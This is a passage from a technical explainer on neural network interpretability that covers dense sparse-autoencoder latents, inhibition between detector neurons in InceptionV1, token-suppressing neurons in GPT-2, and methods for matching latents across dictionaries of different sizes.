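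To find out where dense latents come from, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents. At widths of 16,384 and 32,768, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents when the dense subspace was missing, but the control SAE still learned them. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, and their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

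Dense latents therefore reflect something in the network's activations, but each one may not correspond to a feature of the network. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained with different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different latents within it, so the choice of axes apparently depends partly on the seed. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the network's own features. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

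Some of the explained output vectors track a token's position in its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. The researchers found them by measuring how far activations point along each output vector, in either direction, and correlating this with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Position is relevant at every token, so a network benefits from representing it all the time.

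Other dense latents align with directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. These make up 40% of the dense latents in the last layer's dictionary. They have little direct effect on token scores, but removing the direction of one such pair made Gemma's next-token predictions more certain. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the layer normalisation scaling fixed, so the network seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence through the scaling.

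Two exactly opposite output vectors can have the same effect on the logits when the stream is normalised first. Suppose the stream is (4, 0), normalisation divides it by its length, and the logits depend only on the normalised first entry, which is 1. Adding either (0, 3) or (0, −3) increases the length to 5 and reduces that entry to 0.8. With a fixed linear readout, the two vectors would have opposite effects.

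### Steering along a pair

In Gemma's middle layers, some opposite pairs of latents fire on long stretches of text, and a change of topic often switches which latent is active. In one text, a latent at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents fired on healthcare and a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested whether these directions influence what Gemma writes. They gave it at least 400 tokens of text and let it continue, first without intervening. Then they removed the pair's subspace at the last token and added one latent's output vector, scaled to twice that latent's earlier activation in the text. Another language model judged whether each continuation was more like the passages where the first latent had fired or those where the second had, or whether it was unclear.

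They counted how often steering changed the judge's verdict and what share of these changes went in the intended direction. If steering merely disturbed the text, we would expect about half to do so, but for two of the most successful pairs the shares were 76.5% and 81.5%. When the judge had to compare continuations with passages from other texts, the share of unclear verdicts across the 11 best pairs rose from 2–5% to 53–80%.

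The two ends of such an axis plausibly stand for whichever two topics are current in a text. The researchers couldn't rule out a fixed meaning too abstract for the judge to recognise, and the figures describe the pairs that responded best. Still, the experiment is causal evidence that moving along the axis in opposite directions pushes the text towards different topics. It isn't evidence that one latent suppresses the other, because it changed the network's position on a line that both latents read.

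### Latents for initial letters

Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet latents in Gemma's last layer. Of these, 21 fire on more than 10% of tokens and make up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. Their antipodality scores vary widely, so a latent that lowers a letter does not necessarily form an antipodal pair with one that raises it.

Several latents, some broader than others, often correspond to the same letter. One latent for C fires on 14% of tokens and mostly affects short tokens such as CC and Cs. A narrower one, for tokens that begin with "cu", fires on only 0.6%. Since both act on tokens that begin with C, they can reinforce or oppose each other, depending on the signs of their logit weights, but only when they fire together.

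### Two halves of one quantity

Dense pairs fit the earlier explanation that two latents cover the positive and negative halves of one quantity. A gauge for degrees above freezing and a gauge for degrees below would never both read above zero, even though neither suppresses the other. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) similarly describes nearly opposite latents as jointly reconstructing one direction of the residual stream.

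Dorrell proved that for data along a single line, an optimal dictionary needs at most two latents. For example, the data might take five equally common values, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With a bias of −2, one latent can reconstruct them all with activations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2. With a bias of 0, two latents with opposite output vectors can reconstruct the same values, and the average sum of activations falls to 1.2. A third latent would not help, even if the data included a cluster of extreme values, because its output vector would have to point in one of the two directions along the line, and the dictionary already has a latent for each.

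When the penalty is small, the best bias is the geometric median, which on a line is the ordinary median. If the quantity has its lowest value on more than half of inputs, that value is the median. All other values then lie above it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise the dictionary needs two, one for each side of the median. At most half of the data can lie on each side, so neither latent should fire on more than 50% of inputs, which agrees with the observed range of 10 to 50% for dense latents.

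The same reasoning applies to sparse quantities that can be negative. One that is zero on 90% of inputs, positive on 5% and negative on 5% should also get two opposite latents, each of which fires rarely. But Sun and colleagues found high antipodality scores mainly among frequent latents. Perhaps few sparse features take negative values, though Dorrell's result covers only one line at a time and a real dictionary must represent thousands of features at once.

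### Allowing negative activations

If these pairs exist because activations can't be negative, they should disappear when negative activations are allowed. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) built an SAE that keeps the k activations largest in absolute value, along with their signs. If the inputs to four latents are 3, −2.5, 1 and 0.5, and k is 2, a TopK SAE keeps 3 and 1, whereas AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2.5. One latent can then add or subtract its output vector. In pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", Zhu and colleagues found a latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

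Dorrell reports that the opposite pairs of dense latents disappear in SAEs with signed activations. This supports the idea that each pair represents one quantity, but it isn't conclusive, because a signed latent can also merge two separate features that happen to lie in opposite directions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates this merging on artificial data with k pairs of opposite features, where the two features in a pair never occur together. A standard SAE used 2k latents, and one with signed activations used k. A network short of dimensions might store two unrelated rare features in opposite directions.

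Unrelated features are a less likely explanation for dense pairs. Two independent features each present on 40% of tokens would occur together on 16% of them, but the latents in a dense pair reportedly never fire together. The latents that track position provide more direct evidence because the axis varies with a recognisable quantity.

It is unclear how much signed activations improve a dictionary. Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK generally reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK in tests on four language models. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), AbsTopK reduced the error by 30 to 40% on artificial data but did worse than TopK on activations from a language model and a vision model. Differences in training may explain the disagreement. If most features came in opposite pairs, signed activations would probably help more consistently, since each signed latent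 could replace two ordinary ones.

### Opposite meanings

Latents for words with opposite meanings generally don't have opposite output vectors. An exploratory test on Gemma Scope compared latents for 20 pairs of antonyms at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. For both encoder and output vectors, the average cosine was close to the average for random pairs. The most strongly opposed output vectors, with cosines as low as −0.99, belonged to latents with apparently unrelated descriptions, such as one for "Great" in titles and one for questions about converting measurements.

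Antonyms such as "happy" and "sad" also have a lot in common, since both describe emotions and occur in similar sentences. If the shared part of their output vectors is as long as the part that differs, the vectors are perpendicular, as in the ε = 1 row of the earlier table, but they still have opposed effects on any output that depends only on the difference. The unrelated descriptions of the most opposed latents are weak evidence against a shared quantity, because language models write such descriptions from example passages. Sun and colleagues found that for one dense latent, the descriptions became vague when the examples came from different texts.

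The same exploratory test added the output vectors for "happy" and "sad" to the stream while Gemma answered "How are you?", with 20 answers per condition. Adding "sad" alone made 8 answers sadder, but adding both vectors made only 2 sadder, so their effects seem to have partly cancelled. If the two latents were opposite halves of one quantity, subtracting "happy" should have acted much like adding "sad", but it made 2 answers sadder and left 15 unchanged. With so few answers, these differences are only suggestive.

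## Suppression between specialised neurons in image and language models

A neuron can suppress neurons in later layers of a network, whereas latents in the same ReLU dictionary cannot suppress one another. If the earlier neuron has a negative weight into a later one, it lowers the later neuron's input whenever it fires. The best-documented cases come from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

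InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron uses the same weights at every position in the image. The connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, such as 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. The earlier neuron excites the later one where the grid is positive and inhibits it where the grid is negative. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) infer simple algorithms from these grids. Many of the grids they show are virtual weights, which are products of two weight matrices. These products are only approximate because they omit a ReLU that the network applies between the two matrices.

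### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet includes about a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers. Over three of those layers, one pathway of neurons responds to left-facing heads, and a mirrored pathway responds to right-facing heads.

Within a pathway, the weights depend on position. For example, a neuron for a head with a neck has positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. Between pathways the weights are negative, so left-facing detectors in one layer inhibit right-facing detectors in the next, and vice versa. Both pathways then have positive weights into a neuron that responds to dog heads in either orientation. Here the two grids of weights are roughly mirror images. Their positive regions extend from the centre in different directions, so the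 snout ends up at the same point whichever way the dog faces.

A simplified version with invented weights shows what the inhibition does. Let L and R be the activations of an early left-facing and an early right-facing detector. With weights of 1 within a pathway and −1 between pathways, the later neurons compute

later left = ReLU(L − R)

later right = ReLU(R − L)

head = later left + later right

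If a left-facing head activates the early detectors at 1 and 0.4, the later ones have activations of 0.6 and 0, so only the left-facing detector is still active. If both early detectors fire at 1, neither later detector fires, and neither does the head neuron. This is why Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The comparison depends on the strength of the inhibition. With −0.5 instead of −1, early activations of 1 and 1 give later activations of 0.5 and 0.5, and the head neuron fires at 1.

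The left-facing and right-facing neurons in one layer have no weights between them, so the competition is between pathways. It is also local because the grids cover only part of the image, so two dogs at opposite ends of a photograph don't necessarily interfere with each other.

The base64 latents replaced a broader latent from a smaller dictionary, but here the network keeps both the broad detector and the narrow ones it is built from. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this arrangement, since the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout regardless of orientation.

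Some causal evidence supports the account. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that removing the right-facing detector for a head with a neck causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. This shows that the network relies on that detector, but it doesn't test the negative weights. A direct test would delete only the negative weights between the pathways and check whether left-facing detectors begin to fire on right-facing heads. *Zoom In* also mentions that parts of a head can influence the later detectors without going through either pathway.

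### Curves of similar and opposed orientation

Curve detectors are simpler, and researchers have studied them more thoroughly. Mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, contains ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. As an image that activates one of these neurons rotates, that neuron's activation gradually fades and the neuron for the next orientation starts to fire.

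The main inputs to curve detectors include simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. When the earlier and later detectors have the same orientation, the grid of weights connecting them has positive weights along the curve and small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron adds up the evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. If the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are stronger along the part of the curve that better matches the earlier detector's orientation. If the orientations are opposed, the weights are negative along the curve. The pattern rotates with the later neuron's orientation.

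The negative weights probably help because the earlier detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180°, which the later ones don't. Suppose a later neuron has a weight of 1 from the earlier detector of its own orientation and −0.5 from the earlier detector of the opposite orientation. If a curve of the opposite orientation activates these detectors at 0.2 and 1, the later neuron's input is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it doesn't activate. For a curve of its own orientation, the two activations are swapped and the input is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, only slightly below the 1 it would receive without inhibition.

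Inhibition can be stronger between similar siblings than between very different ones. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe neurons that respond to a patch of one colour surrounded by another. A later neuron of this kind is excited by the same hue and inhibited by slightly different hues, while its weights for very different hues are near zero. In the earliest layers, very different hues do inhibit. The researchers explain that later layers no longer need to separate colours that earlier layers have already told apart, so the inhibition concentrates on similar ones. They chose the neurons in both examples for their clean weights, and other neurons have messier connections.

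*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested the account of curve detection by building a copy of the circuit. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, one author set the copy's roughly 50,000 parameters without looking at the original weights. Olah describes the copy as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. It combines edge filters into lines, lines into early curves, and early curves into full curves.

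The hand-built neurons responded much like the natural ones to artificial curves of many radii and orientations, but were less robust to colour and texture. A vague or mistaken description of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce a working detector, so this is a demanding test. But it tests the design as a whole, so similar responses don't show how much of the selectivity comes from inhibition.

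### Images that excite and inhibit a neuron at once

Researchers usually find out what a neuron detects by looking at the images that activate it most. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that it is a mistake to study inhibition in a ReLU network the opposite way, by looking at the images that push a neuron's input furthest below zero. The ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so training does not favour an input of −5 over one of −0.5. Negative weights matter only on images where the neuron would otherwise have fired.

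One example is a banana detector that should not respond to a duck's bill. The numbers in the table are invented. Excitation is the sum of the positive contributions to the neuron's input, and inhibition is the absolute value of the sum of the negative contributions.

| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | Activation | Activation without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
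| Duck's bill | 5 | 5.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Duck's eye | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eye gives the neuron the lowest input, but deleting the negative weights would change nothing for the eye. Deleting them would make a large difference for the bill, which excites and inhibits the neuron at the same time. Hamblin and colleagues call such images "maximally tense".

To find them, they calculate a contribution for each unit i in an earlier layer,

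s_i = h_i × ∂f/∂h_i

where h_i is the unit's activation and f is the later neuron's value before the ReLU. If the later neuron is in the very next layer, this is just activation times weight. Across several layers it is an approximation, so the researchers checked whether the contributions add up to the right total. Tested on class scores, the totals tracked the true values almost perfectly through most layers, but not when they traced contributions all the way back to pixels or through batch normalisation (a rescaling step that some networks use).

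For one of the curve detectors, the most exciting images contain curves in its preferred orientation and the most inhibiting ones contain opposed curves, as the weights would suggest. In some tense images, an exciting curve and an inhibiting curve appear in different places. In the others, excitation and inhibition come from the same place, so a heat map can't separate them. The researchers therefore generated new images that exaggerate only the positive or only the negative contributions. They checked this method on random neurons in five layers, and the images raised and lowered the neurons' activations as intended.

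They also ran an experiment with 48 people to see whether inhibiting images make sense to humans. Participants saw six images that strongly activated a feature, then tried to pick out another exciting image and the most inhibiting image from a set of nine. Participants were good at finding the exciting image in early, middle and late layers. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the later ones. In early layers, an inhibiting image often looks like an opposite, for instance with the colours reversed, but in late layers the pairing seems arbitrary.

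Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, propose more generally that inhibition makes a detector selective, and report supporting evidence from experiments in which they disabled inhibitory connections. The abstract gives no figures, so it is hard to say how strong this evidence is.

Superposition makes inhibition harder to interpret, because a network may need negative weights just to cancel interference. Hamblin and colleagues showed this with small networks that compute the absolute values of six inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two hidden neurons per input, or twelve in all. In networks with twelve, each input affected only its own output, but in those with ten, eight or six, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. A second set of networks, trained to compute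 XOR, used inhibition even when they had enough neurons, because the output must switch off when both inputs are on. In a trained image network, nobody knows the correct algorithm in advance, so it is hard to tell whether inhibition is part of the computation or only cancels interference.

Interference appears to be common in the deeper layers of InceptionV1. The researchers took 20 random neurons per layer and selected the images with the largest total excitation and inhibition for each. These images differed between neurons in early layers, but neurons in deep layers shared many of them. Some images, such as dog faces, birds and emergency vehicles, were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 neurons. However, the images that activated each neuron most remained almost entirely distinct.

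This makes the curve circuit better evidence for suppression between siblings than the dog-head circuit, which lies deeper in the network. *Zoom In* describes how the next layer spreads a car detector's output over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, so a negative weight into one of those neurons could relate to cars rather than dogs.

### More curve detectors than neurons

The ten curve neurons leave gaps between some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found latents that closely match the known curve neurons, along with new ones that fill several of the gaps. The family of siblings therefore has more than ten members, and the network must represent some of them with combinations of neurons.

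One neuron in the same layer responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE divided it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double latent was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double latent's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-orientation latents rose. This is consistent with an SAE error, though a higher penalty could also break up a double detector that the network really has.

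Another neuron, which responds to object boundaries and prefers fur on one side, appears to split into a general boundary latent and a fur-specific one in the same orientation, which look like a parent and a child. Gorton compared what the latents respond to but didn't study the weights between latents in successive layers, so it remains open whether the new curve detectors inhibit opposed curves as the neurons do. But any weight into the double-curve neuron affects two curve features at once, which is a reason to be careful with circuits inferred from neurons alone.

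### Neurons that lower the scores of tokens

In language models, suppression could mean that a neuron lowers a token's score, erases a direction from the residual stream, or lowers the activation of a sibling neuron. There is good evidence that neurons lower token scores. The evidence that they erase directions comes mostly from weights, and there is hardly any evidence yet that sibling neurons in language models lower each other's activations.

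Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used the distribution of each neuron's logit weights to identify neurons that suppress tokens. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and barely changes most others. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, for instance by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the scores of those that don't.

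Three statistics separate these types. If v is a logit weight, μ the average over the vocabulary and σ the standard deviation, then

skew = average of ((v − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((v − μ)/σ)⁴

A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis means a few tokens have extreme weights, and the skew shows which side they are on. The next table applies the formulas to an invented vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, 100 of which are years.

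| Neuron | Logit weights | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on years, 0 elsewhere | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 on years, 0 elsewhere | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 on half of the tokens, −1 on the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three statistics subtract the average first, so they don't depend on the arbitrary zero point of the logit weights. (Gurnee and colleagues computed many of their figures from cosine similarities with the unembedding vectors, for which this isn't strictly true.)

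Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through GPT-2 medium, but at the very end the balance shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons. The pattern is nearly the same in five copies of the model trained from different random seeds, and similar in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) looked for both types in models that run some of their layers repeatedly. In most of these models, the neurons are mainly in the final block, which runs only once, but Ouro also has them in the repeated block.

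Individual neurons recur much less reliably than the overall pattern. Gurnee and colleagues compared activations on 100 million tokens across the five seeds. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models, averaged these values, and subtracted the same measure for randomly rotated neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) had a score above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. In the later layers, almost all recurring neurons were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

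Neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, fire far more often when the next token is in that set than when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and correct an overconfident prediction. For example, if earlier neurons have made a year 95% likely in contexts where one follows only 80% of the time, lowering the scores of all years by about 1.6 brings the estimate down to 80%. The researchers also found several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens, and suggest that the neurons' errors are partly independent and average out.

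The statistics describe a neuron's output weights as a whole, so a neuron with unremarkable kurtosis may still combine several specific effects. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces a method that separates these effects without running the model on any text. The method starts from a neuron's weight vector and searches for a nearby direction with higher kurtosis over the vocabulary. It then masks the tokens responsible and searches again, 50 times in all. The resulting directions are called vocabulary channels.

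The tests covered channels of 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For 46 to 71% of the channels, text that matched the channel's description activated the neuron significantly more than neutral text did. The same was true for 33 to 49% of SAE latents chosen for their alignment with the same neurons, and for 17 to 25% of random descriptions. Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights weakened the neuron's response to matching inputs and largely preserved its response to others.

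This resembles feature splitting inside a single neuron, except that the channels in a neuron's output weights share one activation, so they can't compete for it. If one channel promotes a set of tokens and another suppresses a different set, the neuron always does both in the same proportion. Kurtosis is equally high for promotion and suppression, so one still has to check the direction of the effect.

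### Neurons that erase what they detect

A neuron erases information when it reads a direction in the residual stream and writes roughly the opposite direction. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a ReLU neuron has input weights (1, 0) and output weights (−0.8, 0.6). Its activation is 3, so it adds (−2.4, 1.8) to the stream, leaving (0.6, 5.8). This removes 80% of the component the neuron detected and adds 1.8 to the perpendicular component. The cosine similarity between the neuron's input and output weights is −0.8, about the lowest value Gurnee and colleagues observed in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M.

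In those models, almost all neurons with very high firing rates have nearly opposite input and output weights. They are mostly in the first quarter of the layers and tend not to recur across seeds. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they don't fully understand. Gerstner and Schütze cite related work by Voita and others on OPT, a family of models with ReLU neurons, where some early neurons detect a specific token and suppress it. Such neurons may remove the current token's identity once the model has used it. Voita and others relied on activations, so their work doesn't establish that these neurons have opposite weights.

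Erasing a direction can also lower a token's score. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, so any part of the current token's vector left in the residual stream after the last layer raises the score for repeating that token. A neuron that removes this vector makes repetition less likely, even if its main function is to free up space in the stream. In a model with separate input and output vectors, removing a token's input vector need not lower its score.

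In gated models, by contrast, erasing neurons are mostly in the later layers. Gerstner and Schütze also counted all neurons that write along a direction they read, whether they reinforce it or erase it. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, these make up 25% of all neurons in Llama 3.2 3B and about half of those in layers 7 to 11. Erasing neurons are a minority by this measure, since more than 80% of the neurons counted belong to a single class that reinforces the direction when the neuron's other input vector gives a positive signal.

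The two input vectors of a gated neuron are usually perpendicular, but they may still help detect the same feature. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1), and a neuron that requires a match with both is more selective than one that uses the same direction twice. Comparing only one input vector with the output vector can therefore miss what the neuron detects.

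One neuron in OLMo-7B shows that weights can be misleading. Its weights suggest that it detects the prediction "again" and removes it, and it does seem to do so before continuations such as "meanwhile" or "instead". But on words like "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the neuron's activation is weakly negative, so it subtracts its output vector and makes "again" more likely.

This can happen because Swish, the smooth function in many gated neurons, dips below zero. Its lowest value is about −0.28, for an input of −1.28. If the neuron's other factor is 5, its activation is then −1.4, which is not negligible. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) shows that models use this range. The researchers selected a small set of neurons that respond very differently to similar inputs, and set only their negative inputs to zero. This made the models considerably worse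 at predicting text, and especially at grammar. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, altering 1% of the neurons in each layer harmed grammar more than altering a control group of 30%, although the researchers had matched the two for their effect on overall prediction.

Those interventions show that negative activations matter, but not that they erase anything. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that late erasing neurons remove attributes that aren't needed to predict the next token. They had not yet tested this by ablation, so the evidence for erasure in gated models comes from weights and a few closely read examples.

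### Do sibling neurons in language models compete?

Language models have sibling neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates that respond to the same word, mostly in the first two layers, and some of these differ in how they respond when the word is part of a longer one. They also found recurring neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, which are the counterparts of the alphabet latents in SAEs. Other neurons respond to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. But the researchers didn't test whether, for example, the neuron for Canada inhibits one for Japan in a later layer.

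Late suppression neurons come closest to being rivals of the neurons that predict the same tokens. They compete in the sense that they have opposite effects on the same scores. However, a last-layer neuron that lowers the scores of years only corrects the output of the earlier neurons that raised them. It can't lower those neurons' activations, because they have already fired.

Neurons with opposed effects do not seem to fire at separate times either. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) compared neurons that boost rare tokens with neurons that suppress them, in groups of 50, across five language models. The two groups' activations had correlations of 0.010 to 0.040, against −0.007 to 0.017 for random neurons. The correlations should be negative if one group tended to silence the other, but they are so small that the groups fire almost independently. An average over 50 neurons could still hide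 a few pairs that do exclude each other.

A neuron in a language model can reduce another component's output. Attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, often direct all their attention to the start of the text. In GPT-2 medium, the typical head copies very little from there, so doing this effectively switches it off. Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to find a neuron in layer 4 that should push a head in layer 5 towards this state. When they deleted the neuron's contribution to the head's input, the head paid less attention to the start of the text and its output grew. This is direct causal evidence that a neuron can suppress an attention head, but it doesn't show suppression between siblings.

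Answers can also compete even when the neurons that detect them don't inhibit each other. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer that solves number puzzles. Some neurons in its final layer each respond when a particular cell can hold only one digit. The researchers collected 1,000 positions with two such cells, where the model gave the two correct moves roughly equal probability, and replaced the activations of one cell's neurons with their averages. The score of that cell's digit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score of the other move rose by only 0.66.

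If the two moves started with equal scores, the rise of 0.66 alone would give the other move a probability of 66%, and the fall of 11.4 alone would give it more than 99.99%. Almost all of the shift therefore comes from the fall, which raises the other move's probability through the softmax. Both sets of neurons are in the final layer, so neither can inhibit the other. The small rise must have another cause, such as layer normalisation or the ablated neurons' own weights on the other move.

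## Matching detectors across dictionaries

Researchers train each dictionary separately, so a wide dictionary has no record of which of its latents replaced a given latent in a narrow one. They infer these links afterwards by comparing output vectors, comparing activations, or moving latents from one dictionary to another. The methods don't always produce the same matches, and their results are relevant to whether any dictionary can be a final list of a network's features.

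### Nearest output vectors

The method that needs the least compute uses only the weights. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to SAEs for embeddings of scientific abstracts, where a single vector represents each abstract. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of output vectors from a narrow and a wider dictionary, then linked each wide latent to its closest match in the narrow dictionary. Wide latents with the same closest match are candidate siblings. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish these links from "feature families", which consist of a general latent and several specific ones in the same dictionary.

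Every latent in the wider dictionary has a closest match in the narrower one, however, even if the narrower one contains nothing like it. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared two GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. The wider one has a latent for "make sure", and its closest match is a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine of 0.35. The best of 768 random directions would reach only about 0.12, but the two latents plainly don't represent the same thing. Researchers therefore set a threshold, often 0.7, which is still fairly loose because it allows vectors about 45° apart to match.

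A threshold can also miss real relationships between general and specialised latents. Suppose seven latents for the days of the week have the output vectors 0.6m + 0.8u_k, where m is a shared direction and the u_k point evenly around a circle at right angles to it. The average of the seven points along m, so a general weekday latent in a narrow dictionary might point that way too. Its cosine with each day would be only 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would match it to none of them. Bussmann and Leask found a similar arrangement in GPT-2, where the weekday latent in their narrowest dictionary is close to the average of the single-day latents in a dictionary of 49,152.

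### Overlapping activations

Bricken and colleagues matched latents by when they fire, using a measure called masked cosine similarity. They treated each latent's activations as a list with one entry per token, then computed the cosine similarity between two latents' lists using only the tokens where the first latent fires. They repeated the calculation on the tokens where the second fires, took the larger result, and drew a link if it exceeded about 0.4.

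The mask allows a rare child latent to match a common parent. If the parent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens and the child fires at strength 1 on four of them, their ordinary cosine is 4/√(100 × 4) = 0.2. Their activations are identical on the four tokens where the child fires, so their masked cosine is 1.

If activations are always 0 or 1, the measure is √(o/n), where n is the number of tokens on which the rarer latent fires and o is the number of those on which the other latent also fires. A threshold of 0.4 then requires an overlap of only 16%. A latent that fires on every token would have a masked cosine of 1 with every other latent, so frequent latents can acquire many false children. Bricken and colleagues chose the threshold to keep their diagram readable without losing too much of the splitting. They found the specialised " P" latents by inspecting them, rather than relying on the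 measure alone.

For close matches, comparing activations and comparing output vectors often link the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two GPT-2 dictionaries and found that, among pairs with an output cosine above 0.5, one measure accounted for 87% of the variation in the other. But Suvorikova and colleagues found that the two measures disagreed widely when matching latents between small SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. With a threshold of 0.7, about 1% of latents had a match by output vector and about 30% by activation. A quarter of the latents in these SAEs fire on each token, so their activations are more likely to overlap.

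### Moving latents between dictionaries

Stitching tests whether a wide latent contributes anything that the narrow dictionary lacks. Researchers insert the latent into the narrow SAE and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the narrow SAE leaves an error r on some input, and the inserted latent has activation z and an output vector d of length 1, the squared error changes by

z² − 2z (r · d)

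Inserting the latent therefore helps only if r · d is greater than z/2, which means the narrow SAE had missed more than half of what the latent adds. Otherwise the stitched SAE counts the same information twice and overshoots.

Bussmann and Leask inserted each of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary into the smaller dictionary of 768, one at a time. They called a latent "novel" if its highest cosine similarity with any of those 768 was at most 0.7, and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise.

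| | Insertion lowers the error | Insertion raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

By this count, 43% of the wide dictionary is novel. Inserting all 657 novel latents together lowered the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%. The "make sure" latent is one of them. When it fires, the narrow SAE's average error rises by 0.59, about twice as much as the wide SAE's does.

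Bussmann and Leask describe the threshold as somewhat arbitrary, but the formula may explain why 0.7 works. Suppose the narrow SAE can represent the wide latent's contribution only through its closest match, with cosine c. Its error is smallest when that match fires at strength cz, which leaves r · d = z(1 − c²). This is greater than z/2 when c is below 0.71. In Gemma 2 2B, however, Leask and colleagues found that insertions stopped helping at a cosine of about 0.4. Perhaps several narrow latents there together cover what one wide latent adds. Four perpendicular latents, each with a cosine of 0.4 to the wide latent, would cover 64% of it.

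The novel and reconstruction categories overlap. Almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. In the weekday example, the narrow SAE misses 64% of what each day latent adds. Stitching would therefore count all seven as novel, even though they are also finer versions of the weekday latent.

Reconstruction latents need a different procedure because most of them overlap with latents already in the narrow SAE. Leask and colleagues linked wide and narrow latents whose cosine similarity was above the threshold, grouped the connected latents, and replaced the narrow members of each group with the wide ones. These swaps usually raised the reconstruction error slightly but almost always reduced the number of active latents. This suggests that the wide latents mostly represent information the narrow SAE already captured, but more sparsely.

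Some latents in the wider dictionary corresponded to several in the narrower one, as they would if they represented combinations of features. In an illustration by Leask and colleagues, a narrow dictionary has six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and a wider dictionary has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries by collecting only the novel latents from a series of SAEs. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed GPT-2's activations more accurately than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the combined dictionaries use many more latents per token. One with 10,485 latents had 110 active on average, compared with 44 in an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

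### Taking output vectors apart

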